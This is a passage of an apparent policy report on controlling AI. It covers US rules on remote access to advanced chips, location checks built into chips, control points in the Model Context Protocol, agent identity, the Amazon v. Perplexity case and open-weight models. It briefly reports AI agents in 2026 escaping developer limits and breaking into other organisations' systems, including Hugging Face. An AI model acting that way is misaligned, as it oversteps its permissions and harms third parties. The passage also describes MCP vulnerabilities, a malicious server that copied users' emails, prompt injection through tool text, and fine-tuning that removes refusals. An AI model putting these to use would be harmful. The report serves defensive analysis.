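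The seller must keep the records and be able to give them to BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. The warning makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it did not know.

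The ownership question covers more than the test that triggers the licence. The 45 per cent owner in Shenzhen, who chose the director of a Singapore company, would fall outside Anthropic's rule on majority ownership. Under the new rule a data centre has to check for control as well as ownership, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include both. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Control is harder to establish than share ownership, and a seller that gets it wrong could be liable.

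Data centres that already served restricted companies get no permanent exemption. Those providing a "significant volume" of compute must obtain a licence within 90 days or face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and says operators must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. BIS has not defined "significant", although the 12 million threshold is the natural reading. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS also has not said what happens if an application is still pending at the deadline. Since BIS reviews applications case by case, an operator may prefer to drop a Chinese customer early.

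The threat has force because data centres need new chips every few years. An American court may have no practical way to collect a fine from a Malaysian company with no American assets, but BIS can deny that company its next generation of hardware. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements on their countries. Its legal reach depends on controlling future supply, so it would weaken if operators could buy comparable chips made in China.

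### Five countries and the Emirates

The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be passed on to forbidden users. It reviews applications case by case and looks at how well each country runs its own export controls. The Johor operator would therefore need a licence for 50 new chips even if it had no Chinese customers.

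A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States does not need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and TPP. But American ownership gives no exemption from section 744.24. An American cloud company in Singapore can import chips without the country licence but still needs a licence to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese customer.

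BIS names only those five countries in its summary of the new destination rule, but the rule also includes terms for the United Arab Emirates. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that in July the US government stopped requiring chip licences for the Emirati state and approved companies, including the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. Holland & Knight describes the November rule as a new licence requirement for the Emirates with an exception for preapproved entities. Legal 500 describes the same terms as preserving the country's favourable treatment, since BIS will presume that it should approve the remaining applications.

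On either account, a shipment needs no country licence if the recipient and all the end users are on the approved list. Other buyers must apply for one and have a good chance of getting it. Companies on the list are still subject to the controls on serving restricted companies. G42, for example, may import the chips freely, but it cannot rent more than 12 million TPP to a company from Beijing without a licence.

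The rule's largest exemption is for chips in the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. According to National Law Review, the text does not reach computing power rented from American facilities. The 2024 proposal would have complemented the rule by requiring identity checks at those facilities, while leaving out most foreign-owned data centres, but it is not in force. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in Virginia under this rule, unless sanctions or another control stopped it or the provider refused. The gap may reflect a judgement that American officials can monitor and stop a domestic cloud company more easily, but without mandatory identity checks they depend on what the company chooses to find out about its customers.

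### Whether the law allows it

BIS avoided the central weakness of the June order by attaching its licence requirement to a physical item. Congress clearly gave BIS power over chip exports and over what foreign buyers do with the chips. Blocking a shipment of 1,000 chips to Johor because a Chinese company will use all of them is an ordinary use of that power.

The argument is harder to make when the chips are already in Johor. American regulations count a change of use within a country as a transfer, so BIS can argue that a new rental contract is one. The operator could answer that it still uses the chips for the same rental business and that the customer receives only a service. BIS used to agree. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final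 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that American controls did not previously bar such rentals and that the rule narrows the old position without abandoning it.

A rental that began before November 2026 and has not changed since is the hardest case for BIS, because nothing has happened that it could call a transfer. BIS has told these operators to get a licence, but WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. That legal question may not matter in practice to operators who need future chips, given the threat to withhold them.

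BIS also claimed that some past rentals had been unlawful under the 2023 requirement, which applied to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says this phrase had always covered a data centre where such an entity was the main remote user, taking more than 50 per cent of the compute. Companies that read it differently "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", reporting themselves for a possible offence.

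The wording gives BIS some support, because "for" is broader than "to", and a data centre built for one Chinese customer that uses nearly all of it could reasonably be described as being for that customer. But National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly state that the phrase covered rented compute. When BIS published the rule, it voiced concern that China could use rented compute to undermine the controls and asked for public comments on the problem, which suggests that it regarded the question as open. The Biden administration then tried to restrict rentals through the 2025 control on parameters. That effort would have been largely unnecessary if the 2023 rule had already covered rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions "contestable". A judge would probably also ask whether operators had fair notice, since BIS had said for years that computing services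 fell outside its rules.

The old and new tests cover different businesses. An operator with 300 H100s that rents 200 of them to a Chinese company exceeds the 50 per cent threshold, although those chips provide only about 3.2 million TPP. An operator with 10,000 that rents out 2,000 is at only 20 per cent, but those chips provide about 32 million TPP, well above the 12 million threshold. Anyone who served Chinese customers before November has to check both, and the first check may reveal an offence the operator did not know was possible.

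Congress could settle the matter for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items. BIS would then no longer need to describe a rental as a transfer. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported that it had still not become law as of 18 November. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again. The act would not make BIS's reading of the 2023 text any more convincing, and BIS's lobbying for it, like the June order, helps challengers in the meantime.

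The 2025 approach covered the finished model, which is what a rival ultimately wants, through an unenforced control on model parameters and a companion rule for some models made abroad. With both removed, the 2026 approach covers the hardware, which is much easier to count and seize, but not the model once training ends. An American company that sends a model's parameters to a foreign data centre now faces no licence requirement written for that purpose, whatever the model can do.

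### Checks built into the chip

A KYC duty works only if the operator performs it honestly. Some researchers and legislators therefore want the chip to carry out part of the check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for estimating where its chips are.

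One way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 400 kilometres away, which is consistent with Johor. A chip moved to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its new owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem nearer unless someone extracted the key.

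Such a test would help against smuggling but would do nothing about the Chinese retailer, because a rented chip in Johor returns the same result whoever is using it. Controlling rentals through the chip itself would require a more intrusive design. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working at full speed unless the owner regularly obtains a new digital licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly with only a fixed number of others. The second design would enforce something like the rule on linked data centres, since a customer could not assemble a large training cluster however many operators it rented from. Neither design could distinguish a permitted customer from a forbidden one without outside information, so somebody would still have to do the KYC check before issuing the licence.

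Nvidia strongly opposed mandatory off switches in August 2025, a few days after China's internet regulator summoned it to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The company argued that any hidden control is a weakness that hackers and hostile states will find, and cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. The comparison is fair for a remote off switch but weaker for a location check, which gives nobody access to the data on the chip. Clipper also failed because customers could choose other products, and foreign buyers who distrust an American control may likewise turn to Chinese suppliers. Most chips already in data centres would lack the new features, so for several years the Johor operator's own records would remain the main source of information.

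### Thresholds that age

Critics of compute controls often object that any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. In the table above, the threshold of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022, but only 223 of the B300s that followed about three years later. As chips improve, ordinary companies will reach the threshold with modest orders, and the rule will require licences for customers who pose no particular national security concern.

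Algorithms are also improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, a task that takes 12 million TPP today would need 1.5 million, or 95 H100s. A restricted company could then stay below the threshold and still do work that the threshold now prevents.

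Defenders reply that an agency can revise the threshold. Egan and Heim asked for one that officials would revise, and BIS published this one as an interim rule open to comments until January 2027. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) add that better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. Those companies will usually reach a new and possibly dangerous capability first, so watching the largest users gives governments early warning even as smaller users catch up with older models.

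This is a good answer if the purpose is to know what is coming, but it helps less with keeping a particular capability from a particular country, which is closer to what BIS wants. Revising the threshold is also hard, because faster chips are a reason to raise it and spare ordinary customers, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. BIS could ease this conflict by setting a low threshold for identifying customers and keeping records, and a higher one for needing a licence. An operator in Johor would then know who was renting 100 chips without needing a licence to serve them.

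## Control through the protocols that AI agents use

Checks on accounts and chips affect who can run a model, but the model's access to things like a bank account or a company's files depends on the connections between the agent and other software. Developers increasingly build those connections with shared protocols. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to give all tool calls the same format.

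The protocol spread quickly. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, although it came from a rival. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of machines. A protocol that so many agents share may be a good place to put rules about them, depending on who handles each message and can stop it.

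### One tool call

Suppose the bookkeeping firm in Lisbon wants its agent to check which customers have paid before sending reminders. The firm's bank runs an MCP server with two tools, one that lists incoming payments and one that makes transfers. The firm's administrator types in the server's address or picks the server from a registry, a public catalogue of servers. The agent's software requests the server's list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the model.

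The bank does not show payments without permission, so the software's first call fails. The software learns where to ask for permission from the refusal or from a file at a standard address on the bank's site. Model Context Protocol (2025) has an "authorization server" deal with the user and issue access tokens, which are strings of characters that prove permission. The bank or another company may run this server, and the protocol does not specify how it works inside. An employee of the firm logs in there and agrees that the agent may read payments but not make transfers, and the software then receives a token for that permission. WorkOS (2026) notes that the token expires soon and works for only one server, and that the agent never holds the employee's password.

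The model now writes a request that names the payments tool and a range of dates, and the software attaches the token. The bank checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that it covers this tool. If the checks pass, the server returns a list of payments. If a misleading email had led the model to request a transfer instead, the bank would refuse. The bank, the authorization server and the agent's software can each log their own part. MCP creates no central log, so an investigator would have to match the three sets of records.

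A rule could attach at any of these steps, but a different party would have to apply it each time.

| Step | What a rule could require | Who could apply it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Connecting only to approved servers | Registry, maker of the agent's software, the firm's administrator | Servers whose address somebody enters by hand |
| Authorisation | Identity checks, narrow permissions, short-lived tokens | Operator of the authorization server | Servers that ask for no token |
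| Request | Spending limits, human approval for risky actions | The bank, maker of the agent's software | A harmful purpose behind an ordinary request |
| Result | Masking personal data, screening for hidden instructions | The bank, maker of the agent's software | What the agent later does with the data |
| Record | Keeping logs for a fixed period | Every party | Parties that keep none |

Large companies can combine several of these controls. Their staff usually log in to everything through one system, called an identity provider. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a June 2026 extension that lets the identity provider manage access to the MCP servers a company has approved. An administrator could then withdraw an agent's access in one place. This gives the company a strong control point, but only over its own staff's agents.

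### A protocol cannot refuse a message

Anyone can use the MCP specification without an account or permission, and messages pass directly between the parties, so nobody operates MCP the way Anthropic operates Claude. If the Commerce Department wanted to cut foreign nationals off from MCP, as it did from two Claude models in June, it would have no central operator to write to. The specification's maintainers could publish a version that required proof of nationality, but every existing server would work as before until its operator chose to change it.

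The control points in an open protocol belong to the servers, identity providers and registries that use it. A bank, for example, can refuse any request that reaches it, and it has to answer to a financial regulator. EU law already requires banks to confirm most electronic payments with two independent factors, such as a phone and a PIN. This rule binds the bank, so it applies whichever protocol the agent uses.

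Most MCP servers are much harder to govern than a bank's. There are tens of thousands of them, so they do not meet the condition that only a few parties hold the control point. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and the protocol's login procedure does not apply to the many servers that are small programs on the user's own computer. Identity providers and the makers of popular agent software are fewer, so they are better candidates for regulation, although a determined user can do without either.

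A rule in the specification therefore binds only those who implement it, or whose customers and suppliers demand it. For example, engineers had standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, by 2000, but Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. Shops adopted it early because card companies required it for payments. Other sites followed after a free service made the necessary certificates easy to get, browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages, and the US government required HTTPS on federal sites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar steps for agents, such as free automated scanning of MCP servers and warnings in agent software about uncertified servers. Card companies could insist on HTTPS because shops needed them, but nobody yet has comparable power over most MCP servers.

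### Telling one agent from another

A token shows the bank that the firm gave some piece of software permission, but it does not identify the model that was running, who built the agent or whom to contact if it misbehaves. Several other protocols and proposals are designed to provide some of this information.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different makers work together. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to connect to it. The Lisbon firm's agent might use A2A to pass an unpaid invoice to a debt collector's agent, which might pass part of the work to a third. Each organisation can check the agent that contacts it, but may know nothing about the person the first agent is acting for.

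In *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual running instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications, or to find out whom to contact about an accident. Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), includes identifiers in a wider plan for systems that attribute an agent's actions to someone, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm. The proposals depend on demand from those who deal with agents. A bank has reason to ask for an identifier if it bears the loss from a fraudulent payment, but a weather service has almost none.

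An identifier is also of little use if anyone can copy it. Browsers and bots already identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send any string. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, has promoted a way for websites to verify a bot's identity. The bot's operator publishes a public key, and the bot signs each request with the matching secret key. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce the signature. OpenAI adopted this method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

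A valid signature proves that a request came from a known bot. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent trying to pass as human. A website can reserve special access for signed agents, but it cannot refuse all unsigned requests without shutting out its human visitors.

The oldest of these tools is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, made it a formal standard in 2022. The IETF stated in the standard that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so the file works only if visitors cooperate.

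American copyright law has given robots.txt little extra force. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that by ignoring its robots.txt files, OpenAI had broken the law against circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. By contrast, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow robots.txt when they gather material from the web. That promise covers data collection but not an agent that visits a shop for a customer.

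### Who writes the agent protocols

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies as a new body under the Linux Foundation. A2A joined the AAIF in August 2026. The AAIF calls its projects open and community-driven, and anyone may propose a change to MCP. Bucknall and colleagues studied the AAIF's charters to find out who makes the decisions.

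Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP. They hold the post for life, and only they may propose changes to how MCP is governed. Six core maintainers, who join by invitation, decide its technical direction. Eight companies have the highest tier of membership in the foundation: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints a member of the governing board and of the technical committee. The next tier shares a single seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. The charter caps the top tier at eight, and for the first three years Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

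The IETF, by contrast, has no members. Anyone can join a working group, whose chair judges whether participants have reached "rough consensus". A committee of ten contributors, drawn at random from regular attendees, chooses most of the IETF's leaders. Twenty eligible participants can petition to start the process of removing a leader.

The IETF is less open in practice than this suggests. Companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. But IETF contributors can remove their leaders, while MCP contributors cannot. MCP could have been set up differently, as other Linux Foundation projects are. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software in data centres, elect its steering committee for two-year terms, and the core maintainers of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, can vote out the lead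 maintainer.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that the leaders could steer MCP towards their employers' products or block features that help competitors, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Unhappy users may copy the specification and start a rival, but most of the companies that might support one already back MCP. Adopting MCP is voluntary only in form, as Galloway argued of the internet's protocols.

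A government that wanted to add a rule to MCP would need to persuade fewer people than at the IETF, and all eight companies are American. But neither MCP's governing body nor the IETF reserves a seat for governments, and writing a specification gives much less power than being able to refuse a message.

Governments have had little success backing separate standards. In the 1980s the European Community and several large manufacturers supported the Open Systems Interconnection model, which international committees designed as an alternative to TCP/IP. The committees wrote long specifications before anybody had working versions, while TCP/IP was already running in universities. By the early 1990s many of the committees were arranging their work by email over TCP/IP.

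The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) seems to have learned from this. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that works with the protocols industry already uses. It has also published a concept paper on identifying software and AI agents and controlling what they may do. NIST could use this work to recommend what an agent's token should contain or how long a bank should keep its logs. In October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues listed the concept paper and the request for comments, but no finished standard. NIST does not regulate companies. Its advice usually gains influence when federal agencies follow it and require their suppliers to do the same, much as government websites helped to spread HTTPS.

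### Security that came late

The first version of MCP had no authorisation procedure. Its maintainers added an optional one in March 2025, including a method that let an unknown agent program register itself with an authorisation server on the spot. Many operators lacked the expertise to set this up safely. In a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested remote servers that used authorisation and found a flaw in this registration method on 96.6 per cent of them. Some flaws allowed an attacker to intercept the codes that are exchanged for access tokens.

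In November 2025 the maintainers switched to a method in which the maker of an agent program publishes a description of it at a web address. Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of 28 July, formally advises against the old method but keeps it for authorization servers that do not support the new one, so an attacker can still look for servers that have not changed. The same revision forbids agent software from reusing credentials from one authorization server with another.

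A protocol also becomes harder to fix as more people use it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official toolkits run whatever command they find in an agent's settings file, so anyone who can alter the file can run any program. One proposed remedy, launching only verified servers, would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way. Anthropic replied that the protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy and that the makers of agent software should protect them.

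Registries have a similar gap. MCP's official registry lets users report bad entries but has put off scanning the code. Even a scan at the time of listing would not have caught an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, because the server behaved normally for 15 versions before it began sending copies of users' emails to an outside address.

These cases show that MCP has had serious weaknesses, but not that it will repeat the internet's slow progress on security. The maintainers replaced a bad method in eight months, and their concentrated authority may have helped them act quickly. Bucknall and colleagues say they have not measured a lasting security deficit in MCP. The harder problem is that the model can mistake text in a tool's description or result for an instruction. The Lisbon agent's token limits the damage by preventing transfers, but the agent could still send the payment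 list to the wrong person if another tool allows it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

An agent does not need MCP if it can use a website as a person would. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional shopping assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next.

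Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that such agents were not welcome in its store. Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself in its user-agent string, and Amazon says Perplexity made it look like Google's Chrome browser. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had blocked the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that shopping agents "operate transparently". It sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

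Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. News publishers supported Amazon, telling the court that advertisers pay to reach people and that a publisher cannot measure its audience if it cannot tell agents from subscribers, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. Perplexity answered that customers should be free to have an assistant shop for them and that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as quoted in Customer Experience Dive. It also said that Amazon disliked agents because they do not look at advertisements.

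In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. The court held that "whoever" means a person or company, and that the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's, since the pictures they received came from the user's computer. The user had therefore accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the criminal statute could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

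Amazon reasonably replied that the assistant chooses where to click, on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which is more than an ordinary browser does. The court accepted that older cases did not fit agents well, and it limited its ruling to this law and these facts. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for harm under other laws, and whether Perplexity could control an assistant so closely that the company itself would count as entering Amazon's servers. The ruling also did not oblige Amazon to admit anybody. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

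The full court left the ruling in place on 10 September, and Amazon turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showed customers a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" had violated its conditions of use. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials, though Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon evidently found some way to recognise Muse anyway. It had also found ways to detect Comet, but the district judge noted that employees had spent many hours on the tools to do so.

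*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that, in the latest ruling, a federal judge had removed parts of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling decides only that Amazon may try to prove those claims. The appeals court had ruled on a browser that works through the user's own computer, so where an agent runs and who sends the request may matter a good deal in the rest of the case.

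Amazon controls its own servers and is as large a gatekeeper as any shop, yet it still had trouble recognizing AI agents. Contract law helps only partly, because the clearest contract is with the customer. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the ruling beneath McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, pointed out that users might now face legal claims themselves. He warned that if every website could set binding conditions on visits, users might break the law without knowing it. But he also asked why the law should not support a site that has clearly said no. Requiring agents to identify themselves would settle part of this dispute, but not whether a shop may refuse an agent that does so. Some governments already limit such refusals by requiring dominant platforms to open their interfaces.

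### Agents that leave the approved route

Comet was designed to get around Amazon's wishes, but an agent may also leave the approved route on its own. If it has a web browser, a command line or a password it has come across, it can reach systems that no MCP server offered it, bypassing the checks on tokens. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies got outside the limits their developers had set, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Better protocols would not have stopped an agent that was not using them, so limits on the computer where the agent runs and on its internet connections matter more for preventing this.

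Supporters of agent identity can reply that it also helps to assign liability. Suppose the Lisbon firm does allow its agent to make transfers, and the agent pays 4,000 euros to a fraudster after reading a forged invoice. The bank's log shows which token the agent used, and the authorization server's log shows which employee had approved transfers. The agent software's log shows the text that misled the model and whether anybody had to confirm the payment. A court or insurer can use these records to divide the loss among the firm, the software company and the bank. If the agent had logged in through an ordinary browser with the employee's password, the bank's log would have shown only the employee.

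Records can prevent some harm indirectly, because companies that expect to pay for it have a reason to limit their agents in advance. This works best against careless firms with assets and a known address, and does little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model and signs nothing. The parties that own the records may also prefer to lose them, and courts still have to decide whose act was recorded. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user accessed Amazon, so a perfect log of Comet's behaviour might mainly be evidence against the user.

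Legislators could deal with missing records by making an agent's provider responsible for losses that it cannot document. This would give providers a financial reason to identify their agents and keep logs, whichever protocol the agents used. The November rule on chips takes a similar approach to sellers whose buyers will not answer questions.

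## Routes that avoid the controlled interface

A customer whom Anthropic turns away can download a model with public parameters, buy access from a third party or sign up with a Chinese provider. A company that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips may find smuggled ones, use Chinese ones or learn to train models with fewer chips. These routes differ in cost and delay, so there may be a workable alternative for one purpose but not for another.

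### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids every identity check, screen and log at the provider's gateway. They pay for the hardware and give up some capability. Researchers usually express the lost capability as a lag, the number of months earlier that the best hosted models reached the same results.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared only cyberattack skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese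 company Z.ai had released in June, matched hosted models that were four months older. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Later figures do not show a steady narrowing. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, though it used different tests from AISI's and included the newer GLM-5.3. A Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, describes a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka that runs to early December. Most of its lags fall between two and six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. But the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2026)) that Moonshot first offered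 K3.1 Pro through its own API and promised to release the parameters later. If the tracker counted from the API launch, people waited longer than 64 days for a copy they could download.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train towards the tests. The essay *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap with closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that poor hosting by outside companies may have lowered open-weight models' scores on the private tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* doubts that a single trend exists. It describes a pattern in which a leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, a check at the provider's gateway would be hardest to avoid just after an advance,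 when the gap is widest.

General ability and dangerous ability can also spread at different speeds. In May 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with the release ten weeks later of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test cyberattack ability. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, did test it, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest leading models, so K3 did not refute Amodei's estimate.

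GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Claude Mythos Preview, one of two hosted models whose skills had alarmed AISI in April. Anthropic's security team, quoted by Willison, gave several models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and by September GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Anthropic designed the test and has long argued that open-weight models lack safeguards, but the result also shows that its own lead is shrinking.

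The lag behind the newest models hardly matters to a bookkeeping firm in Lisbon, since last year's models could already write payment reminders. But someone who wants the newest attack skills has to wait some months.

Many customers choose open-weight models for their price alone. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, one estimate put Chinese models' share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, at 4.5 per cent in early 2025 and 63 per cent in July 2026. That overstates the shift because most people who use Claude probably do not go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. In a Mozilla report covered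 by Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, 73 per cent of large companies had adopted closed models and 57 per cent used open ones.

Governments have few good ways to respond to open models. In late July the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. Within days, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. A ban would bind American companies but not a firm in Lisbon or a criminal anywhere. It could also take a tool away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, safeguards on hosted models blocked the site's requests for help, so it used GLM, a Chinese model, instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports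 that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models does not so far appear to cover open ones.

### Which controls survive on private hardware

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern a model while it runs, including counting each account's use, proving which model produced an answer, filtering outputs and shutting a deployment down. Ansari rated fifteen as deployable now, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. A second rater scored seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari, so the ratings are plausible but rough.

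Ansari then tested each control against opponents at three skill levels in four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it (trains it further to change its behaviour). The fifteen work if the deployer cooperates and the user is not highly skilled. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Fine-tuning also defeats controls that depend on the model's own behaviour. A moderately skilled fine-tuner can get past output filtering, and a highly skilled one can get past limits on an agent's actions. Controls that someone else operates outside the model, such as a gateway, can still work.

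On private hardware, the deployer, the user and the fine-tuner may be the same person. Ansari treats this case as outside the scope of the ratings, but the same reasoning applies to it.

| Control | Hosted by the developer | Run on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and logs | The developer keeps them | None, unless the user keeps them |
| Rate limits | The developer sets them | Only the speed of the hardware |
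| Separate screening software | The developer runs it | The user can leave it out |
| Refusals trained into the model | Present | Present until somebody trains them away |
| Suspension | The developer can cut off the account | Nobody outside can stop the model |
| Checks at a bank or other outside service | The service applies them | The service still applies them |

AISI says that people who have a model's parameters can often reverse its refusal training easily, and refusals barely slowed AISI down in its own tests. The last row matters most for agents. An open-weight agent still needs a valid token from the bank to make a transfer, whoever runs the model. But a person who uses the model to write malicious software and sends it out by other means faces no such check until the attack.

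Running a model on rented hardware leaves the cloud company with some control. The company can identify its customer and switch off the machines, but it normally does not read the model's inputs and outputs.

### Model-sharing sites

People commonly get open-weight models from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. The site is a control point because it can decline to list a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, or remove the files. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the condition of legal reach holds. But it is not a chokepoint, because a developer can publish the same files on its own website or on other sharing sites, including Chinese ones.

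Removing a model from a sharing site does not affect copies already downloaded. These copies are complete and run without contacting the site, so the site cannot disable them and may not know who has passed them on. AISI accordingly says that developers permanently lose the power to monitor users or withdraw a model when they release it this way. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable for everyone within hours in June. A sharing site could block exact copies by comparing their digital fingerprints, but fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and therefore its fingerprint, so this method would miss fine-tuned copies.

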